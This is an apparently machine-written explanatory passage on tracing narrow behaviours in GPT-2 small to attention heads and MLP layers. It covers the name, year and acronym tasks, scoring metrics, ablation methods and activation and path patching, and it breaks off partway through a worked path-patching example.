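# Reverse-engineering narrow tasks in GPT-2 small: tracing a behaviour to attention heads and MLP layers

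## GPT-2 small and what a circuit is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to recover, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, the procedure the network uses to turn an input into an output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) likened this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers were far from being able to do this for everything a language model can do, so from 2022 on they took one narrow behaviour at a time, such as choosing the correct one of two names to end a sentence, and traced it to the few parts of the model that produce it. Such a set of parts is called a circuit. The best-known circuits come from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

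### Why this model

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold this full model for fear of misuse and release a much smaller one for researchers to experiment with. The smaller model has 124 million parameters, but *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) listed 117 million, a miscount that OpenAI later corrected.

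The model has a good command of English despite its size. On the Children's Book Test, which asks for a missing word from ten candidates, Radford and colleagues measured 87.65% on common nouns, above the previous record of 85.7%. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage and requires at least 50 tokens of context, it got 46% right, below the record of 59%. Researchers can also study its internals without large computing resources. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, single out TransformerLens, an open-source library that Neel Nanda began, which lets a researcher store, delete or overwrite any internal value while the model runs.

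*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares GPT-2 small to the white laboratory mouse, describing it as open, controllable and small. The paper also assumes, but does not show, that results on GPT-2 small transfer easily to most language models. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who traced the two-names circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*, made a similar comparison with model organisms. But when they looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they saw signs of more complicated behaviour.

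GPT-2 small has stayed in use long after stronger open models appeared. Its Hugging Face model card, *GPT-2*, showed about 10 million downloads a month in mid-2026. *MechRL* (2026) trained a single program to find circuits for twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used the model for three of its test tasks. Researchers now choose it partly because they can compare a new method's output with the circuits already found in it.

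### One prompt through the model

Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small nearly always prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word. (The literature knows this behaviour as indirect object identification, or IOI; "the name task" is shorter.)

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. A common word and the space before it usually make one token, while rarer words break into pieces. This prompt gives 14 tokens. For each one, the model fetches a learned vector of 768 numbers, the token's embedding, and adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position, from 1 to 1,024. The resulting 14 vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

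Twelve layers follow, and each makes two additions to the stream. Twelve attention heads work side by side and add their outputs; then one MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network with a single hidden layer) reads the updated stream and adds its own output:

x ← x + head 0(x) + head 1(x) + … + head 11(x)

x ← x + MLP(x)

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, or 156 components. The usual notation numbers layers and heads from zero and puts the layer first, so head 9.1 is the second head in the tenth layer, and MLP 10 is the MLP in the eleventh layer. The embeddings take up about 39 million of the model's 124 million parameters, the heads 28 million and the MLP layers 57 million.

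Before a component reads the stream, the model applies layer normalisation to a copy of each vector: it subtracts the average of the 768 numbers, divides by their spread, and applies a learned rescaling and shift. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives 50,257 raw scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. GPT-2 reuses its embedding matrix as the output matrix, which zeromodels' *Run GPT-2 with Keras 3* calls a "tied output head". The model predicts the word after the prompt from the vector at the last position, that of the token "to".

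### Attention heads move information

A head computes three shorter vectors, of 64 numbers each, from the normalised vector x at every position: a query, a key and a value. Write i for the position that receives information and j for a position that supplies it. The head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, for every j up to and including i, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights that sum to one. It then averages the values with those weights, expands the result back to 768 numbers, and adds it to the stream at i. With the four weight matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and leaving out constant terms:

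score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / 8

output(i) = W_O × (sum over j of weight(i, j) × W_V x_j)

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices always act in pairs. The QK matrix, the product of W_Q (transposed) and W_K, determines where the head attends. The OV matrix, the product of W_O and W_V, determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Both are 768 by 768, with rank at most 64. Nobody would run a model with these products because the multiplication is far slower, but they let researchers study the two functions separately.

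The split also predicts mistakes that heads make. In a one-layer toy model, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep", which raises the scores of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Because the OV matrix receives only the word "keep", the same head also raises the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", as predicted.

Attention is usually described as concatenating the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into twelve blocks gives exactly the same output as a sum of twelve terms, one per head. Because the split is exact, studying a single head is justified as well as convenient.

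An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the 768 numbers there by a matrix to get 3,072 hidden values (its neurons), and passes each through GeLU, a curved function that brings most negative values close to zero. It then uses a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers and adds the result at the same position. The vector at the last "to" initially contains only the word "to" and its place in the sentence, so a head must have brought in any information about Mary that the model uses there. Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads for this reason.

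MLP layers are also harder to interpret than attention heads. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function between its two weight matrices, so no single matrix can represent the layer as the OV matrix does for a head. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis and called this a major weakness of their work.

### Reading a component's contribution to the answer

Since every component only adds to the stream, the final vector at the last position is a plain sum: the embedding, plus 144 head outputs, plus 12 MLP outputs. The logit of a token is the dot product of the normalised final vector with that token's row in the output matrix, and a dot product with a sum splits into a sum of dot products. So for "Mary", up to a constant:

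logit(Mary) = (1/s) × [u · embedding + u · (output of head 0.0) + … + u · (output of MLP 11)]

Here u is the row for "Mary" multiplied by the final layer normalisation's learned scale, and s is the standard deviation that the normalisation divides by. Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit. Researchers call this direct logit attribution.

The value of s depends on the whole final vector. Within one run all the terms share the same s, so comparing components is fair. But removing a component changes s, which slightly changes every other term. Wang and colleagues ignored the last normalisation in some of their measurements, after finding that approximating it was complicated and gave similar results. Baroni (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, showed that a modest amount of further training lets every GPT-2 model run without layer normalisation,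 with a small loss of accuracy. The direct contributions are exact in these altered models, but a circuit in one of them need not match the circuit in the original.

The logit lens applies the same multiplication to an internal vector to show which tokens that vector raises or lowers. It was first used in 2020 on the residual stream partway through the model. In the largest GPT-2, the early layers often give nonsense, and a fair guess at the next word forms around the middle. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the lens yields nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, another open model. For tracing a behaviour to parts of the model, the lens is more useful on the output of one head than on the whole stream, which mixes the output of everything before it.

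Neither technique detects indirect effects. A head in layer 2 might be indispensable because a head in layer 5 uses its output, yet contribute almost nothing directly to the logits. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) therefore treats direct logit attribution as a complement to experiments that intervene on the model.

### Induction heads

Induction heads show such an indirect effect at its simplest. Elhage and colleagues discovered them in attention-only models with two layers, and they turn up in GPT-2 small as well. Suppose a text reads "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The tokeniser has broken the surname into pieces, and the right continuation is "ley". Two heads in different layers produce it:

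1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head attends one position back, to "urs", and writes information about "urs" into the stream at "ley".
2. At the second "urs", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches any key carrying information about a preceding "urs". The first "ley" has such a key. The head attends there, and its OV matrix copies "ley" into the prediction.

The later head is the induction head. In general, after A B … A, it raises the logit of B. A single layer cannot do this, because the key at "ley" has to contain information about the preceding token before the induction head computes its scores. Elhage and colleagues call this dependence on an earlier head's output "composition". Here it runs through the key, but it can also run through the query or the value. They later found a bug in the code behind one of their diagrams. The corrected version kept the previous-token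 head's role but showed that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-step account describes the simplest form of the circuit.

Wang and colleagues fed GPT-2 small 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, so that no grammar or familiar phrases could help it predict the next token. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the preceding token more strongly than any other heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and among the twenty that contributed most to the correct next token. In a separate experiment on name-task prompts, the researchers found that heads 2.2 and 4.11 affected the answer through the keys of the induction heads.

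Someone looking only at attention patterns would see that head 5.5 attends to a useful position, but would have no reason to connect this with head 2.2. To recover the mechanism, we have to trace the connection between the two heads.

### The model as a graph

These connections form a graph whose nodes are the embedding, the 156 components and the final output. An edge runs from one node to another wherever the output of the first enters the input of the second. Because the stream is a running sum, each component receives the output of every component before it, not just those in the layer below. Counting one edge for each connected pair gives about 11,600 edges. Counting a head's query, key and value as three separate inputs raises the total to about 32,000. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives this figure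 for GPT-2 small. The graph has no loops because information only flows forward.

Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. To get a circuit's output, they run the model with everything outside the subgraph replaced by values that carry no information about the task, then read off the logits. Researchers can therefore test a proposed circuit by comparing its logits with those of the full model.

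The definition doesn't specify how large a circuit's components should be. Wang and colleagues split each head by token position, so the same head at "John" and at "to" counts as two nodes. Other studies list whole heads, or list edges. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* uses edges for some tasks and heads for another, and warns that the two are not interchangeable. Comparing the size of a 60-edge circuit with that of a 26-head circuit is therefore not useful.

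The word has an older and finer meaning too. When Chris Olah and colleagues introduced circuits in 2020, working on image-recognition networks, the nodes were features: directions in a network's internal space that stand for something recognisable, such as a curve at a certain angle. A feature has a meaning by definition, but someone has to find it first. The heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small are known in advance, and there are only 156 of them, which is what made the early studies feasible. The price is that one head may do several unrelated jobs, so its presence in a circuit does not reveal what it does there. Later work returned to features with a tool called the sparse autoencoder. (Elhage and colleagues also write "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" for the paths through a head's two matrices, which is a third use of the word.)

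### The three-step workflow

Conmy and colleagues compared several of the early studies and found that their researchers had all followed much the same course:

1. Choose a behaviour, write a set of prompts that bring it out, and choose a number that measures how well the model performs it.
2. Choose the size of the pieces, such as heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or heads split by position. This fixes the graph.
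3. Replace the values of nodes or edges with values from prompts that lack the relevant information, and discard whatever turns out not to affect the measure. The search usually starts at the output and works backwards.

Researchers repeat this loop several times, with different prompts or smaller pieces, until they are satisfied. The third step takes the most labour, and Conmy and colleagues automated it with their ACDC algorithm.

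The three steps produce a subgraph. Conmy and colleagues treat explaining its parts as a separate, later task, in which a researcher guesses what each head or MLP layer computes, then designs experiments that could prove the guess wrong. Sawant and Krejčí instead divide the work into decomposition, description and validation, and have the researcher start over when validation fails.

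## Choosing a behaviour, prompts and a score

Three GPT-2 small tasks have datasets documented well enough to show how researchers carry out the first step of this workflow: the name task, the year task and the acronym task. In the year task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the acronym task, it has to complete "The Chief Executive Officer (" with "CEO".

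### What makes a behaviour suitable

The model has to perform the behaviour reliably, since otherwise there may be no circuit to find. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), who devised the year task, give this advice at the end of *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They would also accept a model that is consistently wrong, because a consistent error has a cause too.

The answer should be a single token, so that the model produces it in one run, and it should be clear which tokens are right and which are wrong. The prompt has to push most of the probability onto those tokens. Hanna and colleagues give an example from factual recall, where "Paris is the capital of" works well but "Paris is in" leaves open what kind of answer should follow.

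It also helps if a person can think of a simple procedure that would produce the answer. Wang and colleagues chose the name task partly because it has one, which is to pick the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. A vaguer behaviour probably mixes several circuits, so there would be no single procedure to look for.

Researchers also need a contrast prompt, which matches the original in form but lacks the information the task needs. They copy internal values between runs on the two prompts to see which components carry that information. Hanna and colleagues advise keeping both prompts the same length and changing only one or two tokens, in a way that gives the contrast prompt a different correct answer.

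### The name task

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". They filled these with names from a list of 100 English first names, and with places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. They also used each template with the first two names swapped. Without the swapped versions, the right answer would always be the second name in the sentence, and a model could answer every prompt correctly by copying the name in that position.

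Every name, place and object is one token long, so each word in a template falls at the same position in every prompt. A researcher can therefore average a head's output across prompts at one position, such as that of the second "John". A name that the tokeniser split in two would shift every token after it.

For contrast prompts, Wang and colleagues put three different names into the same templates, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no single name is the right answer. They had considered using other name-task prompts instead. Averaging over those would remove the identity of the names but keep the information that one of them occurs twice, which is true of every name-task prompt and helps solve the task.

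Other contrasts isolate other pieces of information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, go through several for the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to":

| Names in the contrast prompt | What changes | What the comparison can locate |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary … Mary | the right name and its position | components that carry either one |
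| Mary, John … Mary | the right name, but not its position | components that carry the name itself |
| John, Mary … Alice | no name occurs twice | components that respond to repetition |
| Alice, Bob … Charlie | every name, and no name occurs twice | all of these components |

The contrast in the top row changes a single token, which turns the right answer into the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used it for their experiments on the name task. They compared it with adding random noise to the embedding of the repeated name, which needs no second prompt. They advise against noise because it gives the model an input unlike any real text, which they suspect disrupts the mechanism under study.

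### The year task

The template is "The [NOUN] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". Hanna and colleagues took 120 nouns for things that can have a duration, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage", from FrameNet, a database of word meanings. XX ranges from 11 to 17 and YY from 02 to 98.

The tokeniser rules out some of these years. Multiples of 100 and years in the 20th century are common enough to be single tokens, whereas 1732 becomes "17" and "32". In ordinary text, "17" is never followed by "00", because 1700 is always one token. A score that counted "00" as a possible ending would therefore depend on a continuation that the model could not have learned. Hanna and colleagues dropped all the single-token years for this reason. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining start years in each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong ending.

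The contrast prompt replaces the last two digits of the start year with 01, so 1732 becomes 1701. Suppose a component raises the scores of all numbers above the start year. Given the contrast prompt, it also raises the scores of 02 to 32, which are wrong answers to the original prompt. The resulting drop in the task score shows the component's influence.

Unlike the three-name prompts, the 01 prompts still require a number above the start year. This makes the comparison more specific, but it will miss any component that only detects that a later year should come next, because that component behaves the same way on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the general problem with prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Patching between them finds the components that distinguish the two people, but not those that only detect that the answer is a country.

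### The acronym task

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) wanted a behaviour with an answer longer than one token. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, they use prompts of the form "The Cane Knee Lender (CKL" and measure the model's prediction of each letter given the correct letters before it. Each prompt is in effect three one-token tasks.

They built the dataset in three steps:

1. From a public list of 6,775 common nouns, they kept the 381 that split into exactly two tokens, the first of which is only a space and the capital letter.
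2. Of the 17,576 possible three-letter acronyms, they kept the 2,740 that the tokeniser splits into three separate letters. "ABC", for instance, is a single token. They then excluded acronyms with X, Q or U, which few common nouns begin with. (The paper gives two totals for what was left, 1,154 in one place and 152 in another.)
3. They drew an acronym at random and a random noun for each of its letters, 800 times.

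The resulting phrases, such as "Wreck Vibe Zipper", are deliberately nonsensical. GPT-2 could have memorised "Central Processing Unit (CPU)" from its training data, but these phrases are very unlikely to have appeared there.

The researchers use three kinds of contrast prompt to study how the model predicts the L of "CKL" after "The Cane Knee Lender (CK". They replace the current word ("The Cane Knee Tandem (CK"), the previous words ("The Ego Icy Lender (CK") or the previous letters ("The Cane Knee Lender (BJ"). The current word contains the answer, while the previous words and letters are clues to how far along the acronym the model is. Replacing the previous words and letters separately shows which clue a given component depends on.

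### Scores and baselines

For the name task, the usual score is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

The logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, because softmax divides all probabilities by the same total. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other on 99.3% of prompts.

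But the right name received only 49% of the probability on average. Most of the rest went to words other than the two names, since the sentence could also continue "gave a drink to the barman". The logit difference doesn't measure how much probability the two names receive together. If a component raises the logits of both names equally, perhaps because it detects that a person should come next, removing it doesn't change the score.

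The probability of the right answer would register such a component, but a probability already near zero can't fall much further, so a component that works against the right answer may seem to do nothing. When Zhang and Nanda searched for important heads in the name task using the one-token contrast, they found both of the heads known to lower the right name's score with the logit difference, but only one with probability. They recommend the logit difference for this reason.

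For acronyms, there is no single wrong answer to subtract. García-Carrasco and colleagues use the strongest competitor:

logit difference = logit(correct letter) − highest logit among the other capital letters

The average over all three letters is 2.22. The paper converts this to a "probability difference" of about 90.2%, but that figure is the correct letter's probability when only that letter and its closest rival are considered. The difference between their two probabilities is about 80 percentage points. The scores of 2.22 for acronyms and 3.56 for names don't show that the model is worse at acronyms, because the acronym score compares the correct letter with its closest rival among all other capital letters, while the name score compares "Mary" only with "John".

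The year task has many right answers, so Hanna and colleagues add up probabilities. Writing p(y) for the probability of the two-digit ending y, and YY for the last two digits of the start year:

probability difference = sum of p(y) for y > YY − sum of p(y) for y ≤ YY

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

On 10,000 prompts, the probability difference averaged 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points, and the most likely ending was always correct. A model that answered "99" to every prompt would score 100%, so there is a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which would be zero for that model on nearly every prompt. GPT-2 small averages 6.0%, which is low only because the model spreads its probability over many years, mostly the 15 to 20 after the start year. Cutoff sharpness doesn't measure the rest of the range, so it is meaningful only alongside the probability difference.

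The last common score compares whole distributions. Let P(t) be the full model's probability for token t, and Q(t) the probability after the researcher has altered or removed something:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t))

KL divergence is zero when the circuit's output distribution matches the full model's. Conmy and colleagues used it to compare candidate circuits with the full model. It covers the whole vocabulary and needs no list of right answers, so it suits behaviours that are hard to score. However, you can't tell from a large value whether the model got worse at the task, got better at it, or changed its predictions for unrelated words. A circuit that gave "Mary" a probability of 90% would do the name task better than GPT-2 small does, but its KL divergence would be higher than that of a circuit that matched the model's 49%.

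### An audit that found 80% accuracy

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of name-task prompts right. It describes this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, although the earlier figure was 99.3% and the two studies scored different things.

Wang and colleagues counted a prompt as correct if "Mary" scored higher than "John", even if other words scored higher than both. Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated the next three tokens, taking the most likely one each time, and required the first word to be the right name, so a continuation that starts with "the" counts as wrong. The right name gets about half the probability on average, so a lower figure is expected under this rule and doesn't mean that the model ranks the wrong name above the right one.

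Their prompts also differ. They made 300 from 4 templates, 29 names and 8 objects, and one object accounted for most of the failures. When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts (93.3%), compared with 7.5% of prompts for the other seven objects. Across five random draws of the prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75% to 93.3%. The scoring doesn't distinguish between completing a prompt with the wrong name and completing it with some other word, so it is unclear what goes wrong. Anyone building such a dataset can catch problems like this by breaking the score down by object and template before trusting the average.

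### What the prompts leave open

Two different procedures can give the same answers on every prompt in a dataset. On the name task, "choose the name that is not the subject of the last clause" and "choose the name that occurs only once" always agree. Wang and colleagues separated them by inserting "Mary had a good day" between the two sentences of a prompt like Heimersheim and Nanda's. Both names then occur twice, but "Mary" is still the correct answer. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate stayed at 0.4%, so the added length does not explain the errors. The model evidently relies a good deal on counting repetitions. Adding more prompts of the original kind would not have shown this.

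The year task has a similar limitation. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small still prefers numbers above 32, although the start year should be earlier. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats 32. Hanna and colleagues also tried random sequences of years, and after short ones the model mostly continued with a number higher than the last. A probability difference of 81.7% is therefore good evidence that the model produces later years after the task's template, but weak evidence that it understands "from … to", or greater-than in general.

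In the acronym task, the restriction comes from the tokeniser. The filter removed about 94% of the nouns, leaving only those whose capital letter is a separate token that a head can copy. For a common word that the tokeniser keeps whole, the model would need to have learned the spelling. García-Carrasco and colleagues got the same results with made-up words, but these also began with a single-letter token.

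Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts that produced them. Researchers have to test separately whether the circuit stays the same when the template changes.

### Other behaviours studied in GPT-2 small

- **Weekdays and months.** Gould, Ho and colleagues studied "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", which allows only seven prompts, and extended the work to months and numbers. One kind of contrast prompt replaces just the day ("If today is house, tomorrow is") and the other destroys nearly all the context ("If dog is tree, her is"). In one stripped-down version of the model, the top answer was "Tuesday" without its leading space, a different token from the right one, so the prompt counted as a failure.
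- **Gendered pronouns.** Conmy and colleagues briefly examined how the model picks "he" or "she". Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias in an English Language Model*, compared three ways of finding the components behind gender bias, then retrained only those components to reduce it.
- **Verb agreement.** Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, measured the logit difference between forms such as "walks" and "walk" on 6,400 prompts. On the simplest, where the prompt is just a name, the full model was right only 63% to 70% of the time, with 50% expected from guessing. That is a shaky basis for a circuit. Some of the fault lies with the prompts: in the example for the past tense, the right answer is "walked" although the prompt is only "Alice".
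- **Negation.** Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, built 12,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "not" or "never". Their score is the log-probability of a target word after the plain sentence minus its log-probability after the negated one, and they count any positive value as a failure. By this standard the model fails on more than half the pairs in seven of eight templates, and on every pair in two of them. The heads they go on to identify may affect how the model responds to "not", but they can hardly amount to a circuit for understanding it.

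## Finding the parts that matter by swapping activations

Once the prompts and the score are ready, a researcher can test a component by changing its output during a run and measuring how much the score changes. Such outputs are activations, a term that covers every value a model computes as it runs. Methods differ in what they replace an activation with and in how much of the rest of the model they allow to change in response.

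### Ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something that lacks the information in the prompt. The simplest replacement is zero, but this can also remove things other than that information. Suppose a head always writes between 4 and 6 along some direction, depending on the prompt, and later components have adapted to an average of 5. Zero ablation removes the variation, which carries the information, and also the constant 5, which doesn't. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation on the name task, perhaps for this reason.

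Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts, so later components still receive whatever stays the same across the set but lose whatever varies. Wang and colleagues averaged over their three-name prompts, with a separate average for each template, because the same position can hold a noun in one template and a verb in another. The average may still be a vector that the model never produces on a real prompt.

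Resample ablation avoids this by using the component's output on another, randomly drawn prompt, but that output contains information about the other prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deleting information from inserting false information, which it calls "spoofing". A spoofed activation can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it can contradict the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training. Either can lower the score even if the component's own information was of little use.

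A matched contrast prompt causes fewer contradictions because it shares nearly all its tokens with the original, but someone has to design one for each task. The replacement still depends on the original prompt, so it may keep some of the useful information.

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with a constant vector. They use gradient descent to find the constant that changes the model's predictions least, on average, over the task's prompts. They prove that no other replacement chosen independently of the prompt does less damage, because the damage from a random replacement is an average over the constants it can take, and that average can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

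The table below compares six methods on every head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using the name task. The middle column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from contrast prompts, with 1 as perfect agreement.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with contrast prompts |
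|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over name-task prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Another name-task prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over contrast prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched contrast prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

By this measure, spoofing accounts for nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero-ablating the typical component and about two thirds of the damage from mean-ablating it.

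Optimal ablation also has drawbacks, because it needs a separate fit for each component and its constant can still carry any fact that is true of every prompt in the dataset, such as the repetition of a name in the name task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice of zero, mean or resample ablation may change which circuit is recovered, so researchers have to state which ablation they used.

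### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching also takes its replacements from a second prompt, but a researcher can swap in either direction. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, treats it as the field's main causal technique. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the contrast prompt and store those outputs too.
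3. Run it on one of the two prompts again, but overwrite one component's output with the stored output from the other prompt. Every later component recomputes its own output from the altered stream.

Putting a contrast activation into the original run tests whether the component's normal output is necessary for the answer. Restoring an original activation in the contrast run tests whether that output is sufficient to bring the answer back. (The literature calls these two directions noising and denoising.) Write Y(p, q) for the score when the model runs on prompt p but the component's output comes from prompt q, with o for the original and c for the contrast. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, give formulas that amount to:

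necessity effect = Y(o, o) − Y(o, c)

sufficiency effect = Y(c, o) − Y(c, c)

Zhang and Nanda divide the sufficiency effect by the full gap, Y(o, o) − Y(c, c). The result is usually between 0 (no recovery) and 1 (full recovery). If the logit difference is 3.5 on the original prompt and −3.5 on a contrast prompt that reverses the right answer, a patch that raises the contrast run's logit difference to 0 recovers half the gap.

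Testing all 156 components on one pair of prompts takes the two stored runs plus 156 patched ones. Testing each component separately at each of the 14 positions in the prompt about Mary and John takes 2,184 patched runs. Gradient-based approximations avoid the separate run for each component but are somewhat less accurate.

### When the two directions disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to show that the two directions are not symmetric. Components A and B feed component C, and only C writes to the logits. A and B each output 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. In the OR case, C adds 4 to the logit difference if at least one of its inputs is 1. In the AND case, it adds 4 only if both inputs are 1.

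| | Original run | Contrast run | Original run with A from the contrast | Contrast run with A from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A AND B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR case, A is sufficient but not necessary. Removing it changes nothing because B is still on, and restoring it brings back the full score. In the AND case, A is necessary but not sufficient. The same holds for B, while C passes both tests in both cases. A researcher who tests only for necessity will therefore miss A and B in an OR, and one who tests only for sufficiency will miss them in an AND. (In Heimersheim and Nanda's paragraph on the OR case, "denoising" appears twice where they mean "noising".)

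Both arrangements occur in real models. An AND arises when a later head cannot work without an earlier head's output, and an OR arises when a backup head takes over from a head the researcher removed.

The sufficiency test also favours late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Head 0.0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. If the contrast prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron passes because its stored output already includes the effect of all the earlier steps. A necessity test finds the head, the neuron and both words.

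### Choices that change the result

Zhang and Nanda used sufficiency tests to look for the name-task heads, counting a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When the contrast prompt changed the second "John" to "Mary", they found only one of the three main heads that write the right name to the output, because this change only reverses which of the two names is right. When they replaced the first two names with random ones, which changes what those three heads copy, nearly every variant of the method found all three. They therefore recommend trying several contrasts.

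The attention patterns of the same three heads support Zhang and Nanda's suspicion that noise disrupts the mechanism. On normal prompts, the heads give "Mary" an average of 58% of their attention from the last position. With noise on the embedding of the second "John", they give 26% to "Mary" and 21% to the first "John". With a swapped name instead of noise, they keep their usual pattern and attend to the other name. Noise also made head 0.10 appear to work against the right answer, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

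In a different task, comparing noise with a real contrast helped show what two heads do. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with numbers from 0 to 100. The model gave an 88.1% probability to a number coming next. Computing one head's output from a noised prompt lowered this to 82.5% for head 5.6 and 83.9% for head 6.1. With a prompt containing a different number instead, it stayed at 88.0% and 88.3%. The two heads probably help detect that a number precedes the hyphen, but they have little to do with which number it is.

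Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can give a false positive. In the contrast run, the model often gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit, which raises the logit difference as if the patch had restored something. Checking the two logits separately exposes this.

Patching several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each one alone. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers on factual prompts. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. A peak plotted at layer 15 therefore reflects the whole window, and restoring layer 15 alone may have a much smaller effect.

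### Path patching

Ordinary patching measures a component's effect by every route at once, because everything downstream recomputes. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the change to chosen connections. It involves a sender, the head under test, and a receiver, which is either the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head. The procedure is:

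1. Run the model on the original prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the contrast prompt and store the activations.
3. Run it on the original prompt again. Replace the sender's output with the one from step 2, and freeze every other head at its output from step 1. Let the MLP layers and layer normalisations recompute. Record what the receiver would now get.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, leaving the sender alone. Replace the receiver's value with the recorded one, let everything after it recompute, and read the score.

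Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head.

Suppose a model has three components, A, B and C. On the original prompt, A adds 1.0 to the logit difference, B reads A's output and adds half that amount (0.5), and C independently adds 2.0. On the contrast prompt, none of them adds anything.

| Run | A | B | C | Logit difference | Drop |
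|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | – |
| Ordinary patch of A | 0 | 0 (recomputed) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Path from A to the logits | 0 | 0.5 (frozen) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Path from A to B | 1.0 | 0 (recorded in step 3) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

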